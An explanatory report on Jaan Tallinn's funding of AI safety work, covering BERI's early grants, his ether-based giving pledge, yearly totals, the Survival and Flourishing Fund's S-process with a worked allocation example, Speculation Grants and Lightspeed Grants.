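# Jaan Tallinn's AI safety philanthropy: BERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

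## Setting the sum: Tallinn's money, the start at BERI and the yearly totals

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and is now one of the largest individual funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. He reported grants totalling $117 million for 2021, 2023 and 2024. He chooses few of the recipients himself. From 2017 he left much of the selection to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small Californian charity. Since 2019 he has relied mainly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds on behalf of donors, and in 2023 he also used a programme called Lightspeed Grants. He set the size of the budget himself, and from 2020 to 2024 he tied it to a formula that anyone could check.

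### The fortune and the cause

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and used similar technology to help build Skype (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). He became an investor after Skype was sold in 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for backers, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

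By 2020 Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and he sometimes donated it in that form. He gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, together worth about $750,000 when he gave them. He told Kahn that selling the coins first would have meant paying capital gains tax, leaving less to donate.

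His cause is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Kahn traces Tallinn's worry about superhuman AI to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, while Semafor reports that he made that investment, among others, because he was already worried. He came to treat investing as a means of influence. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. He now thinks that plan failed, because people who admit to concern in private resist any remedy in public.

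Tallinn also tried to reduce these risks through philanthropy. He co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

Tallinn uses "endpoint grant" to mean money that reaches an organisation doing the work. Regranting means giving to an intermediary that then picks the final recipients. For example, SFF's second round of 2021 awarded $1.4 million of Tallinn's money to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers still had to decide who would get it. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives a grant for a project without charity status of its own. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, gets its SFF grants through a charity called Ashgro.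 A grant made through a fiscal sponsor still counts as an endpoint grant because the donor has already chosen the project.

### BERI, 2017 to 2019

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, founded BERI in early 2017 to give other researchers administrative help, technical support and expert advice. Because it belonged to no university, BERI could serve several groups and move faster than a university office. Critch asked for $50,000 to start. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the fund gave $14,838.02, all the money it then had, and other donors made up the rest.

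BERI began making grants a few months later, in September 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and in December Tallinn gave the grants programme about $5 million, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In December BERI also granted another $100,000 to MIRI and $100,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of clear thinking. CFAR received $800,000 more in January 2018 towards a permanent venue, and by March a further $100,000 to rebuild LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. Within about four months, CFAR had received $1 million, equal to about a fifth of Tallinn's gift.

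Both Tallinn and Critch, who ran the programme, had close ties to the first grantees. Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked as a research fellow at MIRI, and Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Some of this overlap was hard to avoid because the field was so small in 2017, and in January 2018 BERI set up a separate legal entity, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight of its grants. Still, these ties matter for anyone who wants to copy the model.

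Geography had a similar effect. When a LessWrong reader asked why a European spent so much in the United States, Tallinn, who posts there under his first name, said it was partly because the options were better and partly because of history (Jaan, 2025). When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found his collaborators in those places.

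In June 2018 BERI tried a more open procedure for individuals with its first round of Project Grants, which had a budget of $750,000 and accepted applicants from any country. BERI capped each award at $300,000 a year for full-time work and reduced the cap in proportion for part-time work, so someone working one day a week could receive at most $60,000. No more than half of the maximum could go on salary. An anonymous committee of at least three people, each with a year or more of experience at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival, would rank the projects and fund them from the top until the money ran out. At least 21 per cent of the committee had to come from outside BERI, so a committee of three or four needed only one outsider.

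A grantee who did not finish had to report what went wrong, and BERI could demand the money back if it saw neither a serious effort nor a useful lesson. One reader objected that the threat of repayment would undo the financial security that made such grants valuable. BERI replied that it expected several projects to fail, thought repayment unlikely, and would agree in advance with nervous grantees on what counted as a strong effort.

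Ranking projects is simple and shows a donor which ones are better, but not how much better they are or at what point the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. In SFF's later method, the S-process, evaluators provide that information.

BERI announced in August 2019 that it would hand over the job of granting Tallinn's money to other charities. Critch was to oversee the transfer and expected to go on advising Tallinn, while BERI kept the individual grants connected with its own collaborations. BERI's motive is uncertain, but judging from its work before and afterwards, the most plausible one is that it wanted to focus on supporting researchers. It had begun as a service for them, and EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes it, three years after the hand-off, as a provider of free support to university groups. Choosing among dozens of outside charities had little to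 do with that work.

SFF, which Critch established with Tallinn's support, took over. It started with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme, so the money for its first rounds passed from Tallinn to BERI to SFF before reaching the organisations doing the work. SFF now describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications, while donors decide whether to pay. BERI, meanwhile, became a grantee. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn for its own work and its collaborations, and it often serves as fiscal sponsor for projects that SFF recommends.

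### The ether pledge

Around the time the rounds at SFF got going, Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, committed himself publicly for the years 2020 to 2024. The rule fits on one line:

minimum endpoint grants in a year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

In 2021 ether's lowest price was $718.11. Multiplied by 20,000, that set the minimum Tallinn had to give at $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million, about 53 per cent more. In 2023 the low was $1,190.03 and the minimum $23.8 million; *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reported $44 million, or $43.2 million without software development and administration. In 2024 the low was $2,100 and the minimum $42 million; he counted $51 million in endpoint grants, plus $2 million for overheads and philanthropic software.

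Using the year's lowest price makes the pledge safe for someone whose fortune is in cryptocurrency. If Tallinn had sold 20,000 ether on any day of the year, the proceeds would have covered the pledge, at least before tax. A pledge of a fixed dollar sum could have forced him to sell several times as many coins after a crash. Recipients shared in the gains when the price rose over the years, and the fixed multiplier removed the temptation to decide each January to give less that year. The price of ether is public and Tallinn posted his results every spring, so anyone could check them against the year's lowest price multiplied by 20,000.

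The formula was little use to a charity trying to plan, though. Ether could hit a new low as late as 31 December, so nobody knew the minimum until the year was over. A single day's low could also cut the whole year's figure, so if ether traded at $3,000 all year but fell to $1,000 once, the minimum would be $20 million instead of $60 million. The pledge didn't specify who would receive the money or when, and it didn't count his other assets, including his shares in Anthropic.

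Tallinn also decided what counted as an endpoint grant. His 2021 total included $1.9 million for organisations that regrant, and he conceded that some of it probably did not belong there. Removing the whole amount would still have left $20.1 million, above the $14.4 million floor, but it might have mattered in a year when the total was closer to the floor.

Tallinn gave between 21 and 85 per cent more than his pledged minimum in each of these three years. Factors outside the pledge's formula mostly determined how much he gave, so the pledge is best read as a safeguard against his stopping.

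### The totals, and why they disagree

Tallinn counts by calendar year, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts by round. The table shows his figures beside the totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later ones on SFF's site. The last column adds up the individual grants that SFF lists under Tallinn's name, so it is the better guide to his own part. It is also the best indication of scale for 2020 and 2022, when the table has no total from Tallinn. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

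| Year | Pledged minimum | Endpoint grants, Tallinn's count | SFF rounds | SFF rounds, year total | SFF-listed grants from Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | before the pledge | – | Q4: 2.01 | 2.01 | none directly |
| 2020 | – | – | H1: 1.82; H2: 3.63 | 5.45 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | 14.4 | 22 | H1: 9.76; H2: 9.61 | 19.37 | 18.4 |
| 2022 | – | – | H1: 8.06; H2: 10.0 | 18.06 | 18.2 |
| 2023 | 23.8 | 44 | H1: 21.0; H2: 21.29 | 42.29 | 29.7, plus his part of Lightspeed's grants |
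| 2024 | 42 | 51 | Main: 19.86; chip security: 4.1 | 23.96 | 39.2, of which 16.6 outside the rounds |
| 2025 | pledge over | – | 34.92 | 34.92 | 34.3 |
| 2026 | pledge over | – | Main: 63.64 | 63.64 | 34.1 |

Some of the mismatch comes from bookkeeping. SFF changes its list of grants after announcing a round, so the listed grants for 2022 exceed the announced total. For the last quarter of 2019, it announced $2.01 million, but its list adds up to $0.92 million. Rounds also span calendar years. The two rounds of 2021 awarded $2.8 million of Tallinn's money to two regranting funds, more than the $1.9 million he counted for all regranters that year, so he probably counted part of it in another year.

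Other donors account for a second gap, which was small at first and is now very large. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb contributed $0.5 million to the 2020 rounds. The Future of Life Institute contributed about $1.5 million in the second half of 2023, and in 2024 the institute and the investor Blake Borgeson together supplied $1.4 million of the $4.1 million for security features built into AI chips.

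The 2026 Main Round totaled $63.64 million, nearly double Tallinn's giving in 2025, because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety, joined as a second funder. The grants listed under Moskovitz's name come to about $29 million. Tallinn's come to about $34 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended to him the year before.

An announced total is also a forecast of payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warned that some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete. Of the $34.33 million recommended that year, $9.7 million depended on the recipients raising money elsewhere, and a charity that fails to do so receives less than the table lists. SFF had also already paid out $0.59 million in early grants beyond what the evaluators finally recommended,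 so the expected payout was $34.92 million.

A good deal of Tallinn's giving never goes through a round. In 2024 SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without taking applications, awarded $16.6 million of his money. The largest item was $4 million for Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. Even with these grants included, SFF's list accounts for about $39 million of the $51 million he reported, so roughly $12 million reached recipients by other routes. The equivalent amount in 2021 was between $3 million and $4 million. Tallinn thought at the time that the S-process alone could not handle the sums a high ether price would oblige him to give.

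Regranted money creates the opposite error, double counting. Adding SFF's totals to those of the Long-Term Future Fund to estimate all spending on AI safety counts Tallinn's contributions to that fund twice. The start-up money of 2019 could appear three times, as a gift to BERI, a grant to SFF and a grant to the final recipient. SFF's total for the second half of 2023 already includes $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants, so adding those grants separately would also count them twice. SFF noted that Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes, but he was not the only one.

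The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimates are a poor guide to what a round will give, because every round since the start of 2023 has ended above its published estimate, often far above. Early in 2025 Tallinn promised at least $10 million to that year's round, which closed at more than three times as much. For 2026 SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across all its rounds, and the Main Round alone exceeded that range. Applicants who took the ranges literally would have asked for too little. In practice the budget depends partly on the evaluation, since more money has so far appeared when the evaluators found more that seemed worth funding.

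### The giving against the fortune

In 2019 a business magazine estimated Tallinn's wealth at $900 million, a figure that Kahn repeats. The $51 million he gave in 2024 would be nearly 6 per cent of that, a high share for a living donor to give in a single year. The percentage is probably somewhat too high, because cryptocurrency prices rose steeply after the estimate and he was almost certainly richer by 2024.

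It is now badly out of date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and Forbes.kz credits the company with making Tallinn a billionaire. Forbes reportedly valued his stake at $18.3 billion after the listing. That figure is unconfirmed, and a paper valuation of newly listed shares is not cash. But if it is roughly right, the $34 million he gave in the 2026 Main Round was about 0.2 per cent of the stake. American private foundations must pay out around 5 per cent of their assets each year. At that rate, he would give away about $900 million a year from the Anthropic shares alone, about fourteen times what the whole round distributed with two funders.

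Tallinn has since made no commitment on that scale. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security, under independent supervision, before they deploy new models. He will add up to $5 million more if other donors give twice what he adds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the full prize as $5 million to $20 million. He has not publicly replaced the ether formula with one tied to Anthropic's share price, though the same method, multiplying a fixed number of shares by the year's lowest price, would work easily.

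In 2025 a reader asked Tallinn whether he had an end game for his giving, since transformative AI might arrive soon. He answered that he had no plan. He wrote that his expectations about timing were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

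## Choosing among applicants: how the S-process works

Tallinn mostly lets a panel of evaluators, which changes from round to round, decide what to spend his money on, and then decides how much to trust each evaluator. SFF organises the panel and uses a procedure called the S-process (short for "Simulation Process") to turn everyone's numerical judgements into grant amounts.

### A fund that pays no grants

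The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a website. It publishes recommendations, and other organizations send the money. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn, pays grants to companies. Payments to charities can go through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor proposes grants. SFC also maintains the software. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised a job at SFC for an engineer to improve it, paying $250,000 to $350,000 a year.

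Whoever pays the grant sets any reporting requirements, and SFF does not generally track what grantees do afterwards. Its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, probably learn most about the results of earlier grants when the same group applies again.

Charities can apply from most countries, but not from those the United States has declared adversaries. Companies can apply from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere may be able to apply if they accept stricter terms, such as a commitment to open-source development. Independent researchers must find a fiscal sponsor before applying.

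### One round from start to finish

A round takes six to eight months. For the 2026 Main Round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April and expected to announce recommendations in September. Applicants are only sure to be evaluated if they first win a Speculation Grant, a quick grant approved by one of a set of trusted people. Recommenders can also add an application themselves, but rarely do.

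In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen calls the application process the most complicated he has ever seen. His guest, Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process and runs the organisation behind LessWrong, complains that applicants must copy their answers into several overlapping forms and can lose a grant by forgetting one. Habryka also thinks SFF's small management team, which includes Critch, has become too cautious about whom it will recommend. He was planning a rival system at the time, but he had also spent years trying to get the form simplified.

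Tallinn chooses the Recommenders. In 2021 he listed people he thought would do the job well, asked who was willing, and picked the final six partly at random, aiming for a range of views and a mix of newcomers and veterans. This description comes from *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, the fullest inside account of a round, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was one of the six. Recommenders may stay anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve, including the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

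For each applicant, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally falls, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most. The panel then meets three or four times, for about three hours each. The software shows where Recommenders disagree, and they choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can back as many topics as they like. They keep revising their curves until the end of the last meeting, when the numbers become final.

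The Funder, who is nearly always Tallinn, also draws curves, but his curves show how much he values deferring to each Recommender for the first dollar, the next dollar, and so on. In the second round of 2021, the Recommender with the largest share directed about twice as much money as the one with the smallest.

An algorithm then allocates the money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 at a time. Each uses their own curves to decide where the next $1,000 goes, taking into account what every applicant has already received from the others.

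### A worked example

In an invented example of the rule with larger portions, a Funder has $300,000 to give, $100,000 at a time. There are two Recommenders, A and B, and three applicants, X, Y and Z.

| Value placed on | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, by A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Y, by A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Z, by A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X, by B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, by B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
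| Z, by B | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Deferring to A, by the Funder | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Deferring to B, by the Funder | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The Funder's highest number is the 10 for A, so A goes first and gives $100,000 to X. B goes next, because the Funder's 9 for B is higher than its 7 for a second step by A, and B gives $100,000 to Y. A takes the last step, because that 7 is higher than the Funder's 5 for a second step by B. A values a second step to X at 6 and a first step to Z at 5, so X gets the money again. X ends with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with nothing. The outcome would be the same if the Funder gave A a budget of $200,000 and B one of $100,000 and let them take turns, which is how Mowshowitz describes the rule.

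Averaging the two Recommenders' values instead makes the first step worth 5.5 for X and Y and 5 for Z. No second step is worth more than 3.5, so each applicant gets $100,000. Z gets funded because it is the second choice of both Recommenders, whereas under turn-taking it gets nothing. X does best under turn-taking because one Recommender is very keen on it, even though the other sees almost no point in it.

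Turn-taking also has the advantage that Recommenders gain nothing by exaggerating. Only the order of a Recommender's own numbers matters, so the allocation wouldn't change if B multiplied all of them by ten. Under averaging, the same inflation would give Y $200,000, Z $100,000 and X nothing.

Recommenders can still game the rule in other ways. Suppose A and B both like the same charity best. Whoever pays for it has less left for everything else, so each gains by ranking it low and leaving it to the other, and if both do so it may get nothing. Habryka answers that the Funder decides last, can see who has reasoned well, and can reduce the share of anyone who seems to be doing this. Mowshowitz thought his colleagues in 2021 were cooperating in good faith, but that depends on the people, and a donor copying the method would need to consider this when choosing Recommenders.

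### Why the Funder moves last

Recommenders rank far more applicants than they expect to have money to fund. The Funder can therefore use the software to see which grants another million dollars would support before deciding whether to give it. This is the simulation that the S-process is named after. Habryka considers it the main attraction for a wealthy donor, who would otherwise have to hire staff and trust them with the money before seeing any results. It probably also helps explain why rounds so often exceed their estimates, since the Funder can see which grants just missed the cutoff and decide to pay for them too.

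Tallinn can adjust the amounts after the simulation and make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The S-process recommended $223,000 for the group.

### One champion, and no way to object

SFF says it prefers projects that excite at least one Recommender to projects that everyone finds acceptable. That suits a field where nobody knows what will work and a committee would tend to pick the safest applicants. The drawback is that a Recommender cannot block a project they think is dangerous. They can only give it zero, as they would a useless project, and a colleague can still fund it.

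Mowshowitz connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides the outcome because any member can act alone. In 2021 he objected strongly to a grant for the AI Objectives Institute, which he believed wanted to use AI to advance a political agenda, but the institute received the grant anyway. A co-founder replied under his post that the institute was trying hard to avoid such an agenda and had probably explained itself badly. In 2024 the institute received a recommendation of $538,000. Most of it came from one group of three Recommenders, and Mowshowitz's group gave nothing.

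SFF has gradually given objectors less power over grants. The first round, at the end of 2019, included some form of veto, according to an abstract of SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. By the second round of 2021, a single objector could keep a grant off the public list but not block it. That year's panel unanimously gave up this power too, because anyone who didn't use it would seem to be endorsing the grant. Since 2022, Recommenders have been able to publicly disown a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 with two asterisks.

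Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative numbers and, before anyone took a turn, funding whatever most of the panel supported. In 2024 SFF introduced something closer to his second idea: the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member whose curves average those of the real Recommenders, each given equal influence. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, so about a tenth of the money is now allocated by broad agreement.

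That tenth can be decisive for an applicant like Z. All of the $97,000 that The Future Society, a policy organisation, received in 2024 came from the average, as did $676,000 of the $919,000 that the research group FAR AI received in 2025. But the numbers being averaged never fall below zero, so someone who objects to an applicant still can't offset other people's support with a negative number.

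### From a spreadsheet to three tracks

The first round ran on a spreadsheet, which an app later replaced. Other donors joined some rounds, with two Funders taking part in the first half of 2021 and three in the second. Each Funder draws separate curves, so the same panel can produce quite different sets of grants. When the Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn in late 2023, its money went to only four organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was recommended for $769,000 from the institute's share and $60,000 from Tallinn's.

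In 2024 SFF doubled the panel to twelve and divided it into tracks, each with its own budget. The Main Track had six members, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. That year SFF also ran a separate round for proposals on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the AI chip security features mentioned earlier. For 2026 it added rounds on three other themes.

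The tracks look like a way of reserving money for particular subjects. The results, in millions of dollars, suggest they don't work that way.

| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 recommended | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6) | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track (3) | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track (3) | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |

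Much of the 2025 round's excess over its overall estimate of $10 million to $20 million came from the Freedom Track, which recommended three and a half times the top of its own estimated range. The track's three members directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each Main Track member and $0.6 million for each Fairness Track member.

Little of this has to do with freedom as a subject. Applicants could flag their project for either specialised track or both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that projects flagged for freedom alone received only $1.11 million, and those flagged for both received $10.71 million. Even if all of that money had come from the Freedom Track, its members would still have given more than $2 million to projects not flagged for freedom.

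SFF says only that Recommenders crossed the boundaries so much that the tracks became less meaningful. But each Recommender's share depends on the Funder's curves, so the most likely explanation is that Tallinn found the Freedom Recommenders' judgement unusually persuasive. For 2026, SFF again estimated $2 million to $4 million for each of the two specialised tracks. Knowing who is on the panel is more useful to an applicant than knowing which track has the larger budget.

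The panels disagree a good deal. About a third of the nearly ninety recommendations in 2025 got all their money from a single track. The research programme PIBBSS got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track, so with different Recommenders it might have received almost nothing. Because results can depend so much on the Recommenders, SFF encourages rejected applicants to try again.

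### What it is like to be a Recommender

Mowshowitz served again in 2024 and 2025. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) follows up on his complaints about 2021.

His main complaint was lack of time. In 2021 he found that some applicants won six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation, and he proposed hiring assistants to look into every organisation before the panel started. By 2024 there were well over 100 applications, more than twice as many as before, but Recommenders had the same amount of time. He read most applications once and followed a few links, and he spoke to the promising applicants by phone for 30 to 60 minutes. His own decisions affected about $1 million.

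Some later changes helped. The Speculation Grant requirement removed many weak applications, and he used the AI model Claude to get through the reading. Other changes made the problem worse. The Synthetic Mean Recommender uses everyone's numbers, so he could not skip applicants he did not intend to fund. The tracks met separately, so he could compare notes with only two other people.

Habryka finds it absurd that SFF wants every Recommender to read everything, and would let them specialise and ignore fields they know nothing about. Specialising would save a lot of time, but some applicants would then have only one or two Recommenders who might champion them, and an average that included blank entries would mean little.

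Mowshowitz's second complaint concerned the rewards for asking for too much. In 2021 a Recommender could set only three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and how far the line between them bent. By default it was straight. If the first dollar is worth *v*, the last useful dollar is number *L*, and the Recommender has better uses for money once its value falls to *c*, then

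grant = *L* × (1 − *c*/*v*)

The grant is proportional to *L*, and Recommenders tended to base *L* on the amount requested. If *c* is half of *v*, a group that convincingly asks for $1 million gets $500,000, while an equally good group that asks for $100,000 gets $50,000. Mowshowitz regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request.

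He published this as advice to apply, ask for a lot, have a credible plan for spending it, tell a story that fits what funders already believe, and avoid anything that makes people uneasy. In 2024 he read applications that seemed to follow it. In its clearest fix to the process, SFF had by then replaced the three settings with curves made of several straight segments, so a Recommender could value the first $100,000 highly and everything after it at nothing. Mowshowitz also went through his numbers to reward modest requests. He guesses that asking for somewhat more still helps, but much less than it did, and for at least one Recommender a large request counted against the applicant.

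Insiders' advantage has proved harder to remove. In 2021 most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Mowshowitz, who does not belong to the movement, saw no bad faith in this. People inside the network knew that the round existed and what the panel wanted to hear, and busy Recommenders relied on their friends' opinions. One commenter objected that Mowshowitz was too harsh about the movement, given that he also rated it above the popular alternatives. Mowshowitz replied that he was criticising particular faults, and that the movement could have them and still be unusually good.

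Some Recommenders distrusted the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, because it had not corrected an error in its estimate of the risk of war. Mowshowitz suspected that they were holding it, as an outsider, to a stricter standard than better-connected groups. The panel funded it anyway. After his post appeared, he spent several hours on the phone with its director, which nobody had made time for during the round, and the director came to accept the point and corrected the figure.

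Three years later he still saw a serious insider problem and did not know how to solve it within this structure. He was most confident in a project when someone he trusted worked on it or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself, which is the only one of these a newcomer can offer.

In 2026 Liron Shapira, a Main Track Recommender, publicly offered to read applicants' descriptions before they submitted them. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), by an applicant who accepted the offer, reports that Shapira's comments improved the application and argues that SFF should make such help a formal part of the process. SFF currently gives feedback only to applicants it recommends, so the outsiders who most need to know why they were rejected get no explanation.

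## Paying out: Speculation Grants, Lightspeed Grants and Matching Pledges

An SFF round takes six to eight months, and the money arrives only after that. A university laboratory can usually wait that long, but a new group with three salaries to pay often can't. Tallinn and the people around him have tried several ways of paying sooner. Since 2025 they have also made some grants conditional on other donors giving too, and those grants are paid later.

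### Speculation Grants

In 2022, SFF and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, who could each approve quick grants alone. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* put their combined budget at about $4 million. By February 2025, there were about 40 Speculators with roughly $20 million between them, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks them. Some stay anonymous, but the public list includes Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI.

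A Speculator can approve a grant without anyone else's agreement and only has to tell the other Speculators. The decision can come within a week, and most applicants hear within a month. A charity then usually gets the money in about 20 business days, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. In a bad case, the quick route therefore takes about five months, not much less than a regular grant round. Applicants also have to fill in the same long form as for a round.

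The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first Speculators, with $200,000 to allocate. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), he asked his blog's readers for one-paragraph pitches and said he would mostly avoid AI risk, since other Speculators already covered it. He reported in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that he got about 20 good proposals and split the money among nine programmes that teach mathematics and science to schoolchildren. A foundation that had read about the grants then asked him where to give another $250,000 in the same field. He later said in *WINNERS of the Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that it was the Packard Foundation.

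A committee would probably not have spent Tallinn's money this way. Whether that is a strength depends on how much a donor wants to find things his usual advisers would miss. The same freedom led to a $20,000 grant to the Cave Exploration Society, and SFF warned from the start that these grants might not fit its long-term vision.

### How the later round settles an early grant

A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If the advance is *Y* and the round recommends *Z*, then

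further payment = max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

so the applicant ends up with whichever of the two is larger. In 2025 the forecasting platform Metaculus had an advance of $65,000 and a recommendation of $750,000, which left $685,000 to pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had an advance of $433,911 and a recommendation of only $289,000. It got nothing more, but it kept the extra $144,911.

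Seven recipients in 2025 had advances larger than their recommendations, and the differences add up to the $0.59 million of extra spending that SFF reported for the round. That is about 8 per cent of the $7.67 million in advances on SFF's list, a small cost for getting money out faster. The true cost is probably higher, because the list omits anyone who got an advance but no recommendation.

The round also changes the Speculators' budgets. Suppose a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. The evaluators' curves determine what that money is worth on a scale where the best dollar Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, the grant is worth $33,000. Tallinn then decides how much to put back into Speculators' budgets in total, and therefore whether the programme grows. The Speculators share that amount in proportion to the value of their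 grants. If Tallinn puts back three times the total value, this Speculator gets $99,000 and ends with $249,000. If he puts back only the total value, the Speculator gets $33,000 and ends with $183,000.

SFF calls these entries "impact futures", but a panel's opinion determines their value a few months later, when few projects have had any impact. Speculators can therefore increase their budgets by predicting what the panel will like. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it also rewards agreeing with the panel, and someone with Aaronson's tastes would probably end up with a smaller budget.

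### From fast lane to entrance

Speculation Grants began as a way to help applicants who needed money quickly. They have since become the normal way to enter a funding round, because a grant of any size guarantees that the Recommenders will at least skim the application. Speculators can approve grants for a round until two weeks after its deadline, and later grants count towards the next round.

The sizes of the 2025 grants show the change. Of SFF's 88 announced recommendations, 82 went to applicants with a Speculation Grant, and just over half of those Speculation Grants were for $40,000 or less. The Future Society received an advance of $10,000 and was recommended for $336,000. An advance that small does little for a group's finances, so it probably served mainly to get the application read.

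The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that over 95 per cent of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. That percentage counts only applications that reached evaluation, so it doesn't show how likely Speculators are to approve a request. If 1,000 groups applied, Speculators approved 100 and Recommenders added four others, the panel would evaluate 104 applications. About 96 per cent of those would have a Speculation Grant, even though Speculators had turned down nine out of ten applicants. The percentage would be just as high if Speculators had approved nearly everyone. To work out the approval rate, applicants would need to know how many requests Speculators receive.

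The arrangement saves the Recommenders' time and lets a single enthusiastic Speculator admit an unusual project. It also gives a small network a second point of control. Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. SFF excludes a Speculator's own numbers when it sets that person's budget, but the rule doesn't stop the same person from admitting an applicant and then arguing for it on the panel.

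The themed rounds of 2026 made the problem more visible. SFF promised that its rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement would have Recommenders with relevant expertise, but it had no specialised Speculators. A climate project therefore first had to interest a Speculator, and most of the publicly named Speculators work on AI.

### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka thought the whole process could be faster and simpler, not just the exceptions. In June 2023 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main funder. It offered $5 million and accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. The application was supposed to take one or two hours, and Lightcone held weekly online sessions where people could fill it in together. About five evaluators would decide within 60 days. Applicants who needed an answer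 within 14 days could ask for an urgent grant, which SFF's Speculators would fund from their existing budgets.

Unlike SFF, Lightspeed arranged a fiscal sponsor for individuals who needed one.

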